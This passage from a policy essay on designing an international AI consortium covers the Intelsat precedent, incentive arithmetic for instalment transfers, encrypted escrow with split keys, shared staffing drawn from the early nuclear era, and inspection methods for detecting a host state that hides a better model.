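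An equal endowment would move advanced models and the know-how behind them into other countries' data centres, so export controls like these could block it. Common custody would require fewer transfers, since members would use the models remotely. China's controls suggest that governments have started to treat AI know-how as something to license and withhold, as the United States already does with advanced chips, but they don't show that China would refuse to join a consortium. A treaty could require every member to exempt the endowment from its export laws. Members would want those exemptions in force before they contributed anything, because a legislature could easily fail to pass them later.

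### How Intelsat's monopoly ended

The Forethought plan is modeled on Intelsat, whose international monopoly has ended. A group of mostly Western governments created Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States took part through a company called Comsat, which initially held about 61 percent of the investment and the votes. Like the Forethought draft, the founding agreement was interim. Its signatories aimed to have a permanent agreement in force by the start of 1970, but the negotiations ran late and it took effect in 1973. The permanent agreement limited any one member to 40 percent of the votes.

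Intelsat is an encouraging precedent because its dominant member gave up its majority peacefully. It also gives reason to distrust a treaty that leaves the final terms for later. Intelsat's members could tolerate three extra years of interim rules because the satellites kept working and nobody feared that a delay would decide the balance of power.

Members had also agreed not to set up competing international systems that would do Intelsat significant economic harm. That protection weakened in the 1980s, when the United States began to allow private competitors, and fibre-optic cables later took much of the telephone traffic. In 2000 Congress passed a law that threatened to restrict Intelsat's business in the American market unless it became a private company, which it did in July 2001. The national telecoms operators that had invested in it received shares in proportion to their investments,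 and a small intergovernmental body remained to make sure the company kept serving poor and remote countries. Private investors bought the company a few years later.

Intelsat shows that more than 140 governments can wind up a joint monopoly in an orderly way, but also how much the strongest member's legislature can influence the timing and the terms. The members divided ownership in proportion to what they had invested because they couldn't copy the satellites. If an AI consortium followed this example, one private company would own the final models, and members would receive shares they could sell. This would satisfy a member that wanted a return on its money, but would do very little for one that wanted protection from its rivals, especially if those rivals could buy the company.

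### Paying in instalments

Consortium designers could make the promise more believable by having the host transfer the know-how gradually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the host would gain 50 by keeping the whole package and lose 8 in trade and trust by breaking its promise. If the whole transfer is scheduled for the last day, the host does better by keeping the package.

Suppose the host transfers the package in ten equal yearly parts, and the other members pay the host 10 a year as long as the parts keep arriving.

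1. In the tenth year only one part is left. By keeping it the host would gain 5 and lose 8, so it hands it over.
2. In the ninth year it could gain 10 by keeping the last two parts, but it would lose the final payment of 10 as well as the 8.
3. In the first year it could gain 50 by keeping everything, but it would lose nine later payments, worth 90, and the 8.

The host therefore has a reason to deliver every time. With only five parts, however, each would be worth 10 to the host, more than the 8 it would lose by cheating at the end. Members would expect it to keep the last part, so they would stop paying before then, and the end-game argument would apply again.

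Real instalments would be hard to keep equal, because newer AI is worth much more than older AI. If the value of everything the consortium had learned doubled every year, half of the total would come from the last year alone, however many years the consortium lasted. Members would have to make transfers much more often to keep the last one small:

| Time between transfers | Share of total value in the last transfer | Host's gain from keeping it |
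|---|---|---|
| One year | 50% | 25 |
| Three months | 16% | 8 |
| One month | 6% | 3 |

With these numbers, the host would have a clear reason to make the final transfer only if transfers were monthly. The same calculation makes the Acheson–Lilienthal schedule a weaker model for AI, because that schedule held back the most dangerous knowledge until last.

Monthly transfers would also defeat much of the purpose of a consortium. Every member would always have nearly the best model, and having so many copies would raise the risk of theft and misuse. Members would have less to lose by leaving, since each could take almost everything with it. Instalments of safety tools, training and older models avoid most of these problems, but they leave the most valuable part until the end.

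### Escrow with a fixed release date

Escrow could reduce both problems. In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something and releases it once a condition is met. Software buyers use it to make sure they can get the source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. A consortium could send every member an encrypted copy of its latest models, code and data each month, and release the key when the consortium ends. Members would have the files on their own territory but could not use them until then.

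The greatest advantage of escrow is that the transfer would go ahead unless someone stopped it. In 1946 the United States could cut Britain off by refusing to send anything. A host that changed its mind under escrow would have to recover files from thirty countries or stop the release of the key. If it stopped making deposits, the other members would know within a month, while they still had contributions to withhold.

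Nobody should be able to block the release alone or open the files early. Splitting the key among the founders helps, but a single threshold trades one risk against the other. If any three of nine founders could open the files, three might do so years too soon, and if it took eight, any two could block the release forever.

The consortium could get round this by making the files easier to open on the release date. It could divide the key into fourteen parts, any eight of which would unlock the files. The nine founders would hold one part each, and a neutral body would hold the other five and publish them on the day of the sunset. Before that day, eight of the nine founders would have to agree to open the files. Afterwards, any three founders could open them for everyone. If the neutral body refused to publish its parts, eight founders could still open the files. The weak point is that the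 neutral body and three founders could secretly open the files early.

Members might prefer to rely on cryptography instead of a neutral body. A time-lock puzzle reveals a key only after a long series of calculations that nobody can speed up by using more computers at once. But it is very hard to predict how long the calculations will take. In 1999 Ron Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, published a puzzle designed to last about 35 years. A programmer solved it in 2019 after three and a half years of computing. A consortium building AGI could expect even bigger surprises from better chips and algorithms.

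A fixed release date also gives members a known last day, which encourages them to prepare for a race. It commits the consortium to releasing the files even if researchers discover shortly beforehand that the models are dangerous. A clause that let members postpone the release for safety would solve the second problem, but a host could also use it to keep its lead. One compromise would be to allow a single extension of limited length, such as a year, if most members other than the host approve.

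Escrow protects only what the consortium can put in a file, which leaves out chips and practical skill.

### Staff from every member

In 1946, Britain's best protection against losing access to American nuclear information was its scientists returning from the Manhattan Project. According to *What's the Context?*, American officials knew that the scientists' expertise made Britain the country most likely to build a bomb next. Congress could stop new information from reaching them but couldn't remove what they had already learned. An AI consortium could give every member similar protection by training staff from each one inside the project. If the promise were then broken, each member would still have part of what it was owed.

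Goldstein and Salib see another benefit in mixing researchers from rival countries. Silicon Valley companies regard it as a leak when their researchers swap ideas with competitors' researchers at parties, but the same conversations would help a laboratory whose purpose is to keep two countries level. These conversations would also make it harder to hide a better model, because somebody from each country might hear about it.

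For this to work, the treaty would have to guarantee that staff could go home. *The American Secretary of the Combined Policy Committee to the British Secretary*, a letter by Arneson, records a proposal made in December 1949 by the general manager of the American atomic energy agency. He suggested that leading British and Canadian scientists join the American weapons programme in exchange for full cooperation. He argued that building weapons facilities in Britain would occupy these scientists for years, although they could contribute more in the United States, and he accepted that his plan would curtail the British effort. A consortium with long contracts and strict non-compete clauses could drain its smaller members of talent in the same way. ITER staff serve terms of up to five years. With the same terms, a consortium lasting ten years could train at least two groups from each member.

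Shared staffing can also destroy the political support the promise depends on. In early 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the authorities arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the wartime project. Brown describes how, at about this time, a section of the McMahon bill called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". In February 1950 the exposure of Klaus Fuchs ended the little remaining chance of a joint British and American programme. A consortium with staff from thirty countries would probably have at least one such scandal. If members waited until the sunset to share anything, a scandal the year before could leave them with nothing, which is another reason to make the encrypted deposits early.

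### Checking that the model is the best one

When members opened the files, matching fingerprints would prove that everyone had received the same model. To check that it was the model they had been using, members could keep a private list of questions and the consortium's answers, then ask the new copy the same questions. If the host had swapped in a weaker model, the new copy would do noticeably worse. This test could not reveal a better model that nobody outside the host's team had used.

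To find a hidden model, inspectors would have to account for the computing that went into it. If the consortium had a million H100 chips and inspectors could account for 95 percent of the chips' work, the other 5 percent would equal the work of 50,000 chips. At the speed used in the earlier examples, that many chips could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, more than half of the 10^27 FLOP above which the Forethought draft requires approval. Inspectors would therefore need to trace nearly all the work, and to inspect the host's national data centres as well.

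Computing records would still miss some improvements. The host could secretly give the official model a little extra training that made it much better at hacking or AI research, and this might use a tiny fraction of the compute of a full training run. Employees would be more likely than inspectors to notice, so the consortium could offer large rewards and residence abroad to any who reported a hidden project.

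Barnard and colleagues faced a version of this problem in 1946, as the text on Atomic Archive shows. They wanted every country in the negotiations to understand atomic energy well enough to recognise whether anything important was missing. For AI, each member would need a few experts who knew what a complete training recipe looked like and could try to rebuild a small version of the model from the files. If the small model fell well short of the consortium's own results, something would probably be missing. The test would cost little compared with a full training run, and members could repeat it every year on sample deposits, inside a secure site, long before the consortium ended.

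Members would still have to decide what to do if they found a hidden model after the consortium closed. They could keep a small inspectorate running for several years and require any member to hand over a model it had built before the sunset. They could also ask the host to put up collateral in advance, such as some of its own chips in data centres on other members' territory, which it would lose if inspectors found that it had cheated. In the instalment example, the host would gain 50 by keeping the package and already stood to lose 8, so the chips would have to be worth more than 42 to it to deter cheating. If inspectors had only an even chance of catching it, and it lost the 8 only when caught, the chips would have to be worth more than 92.
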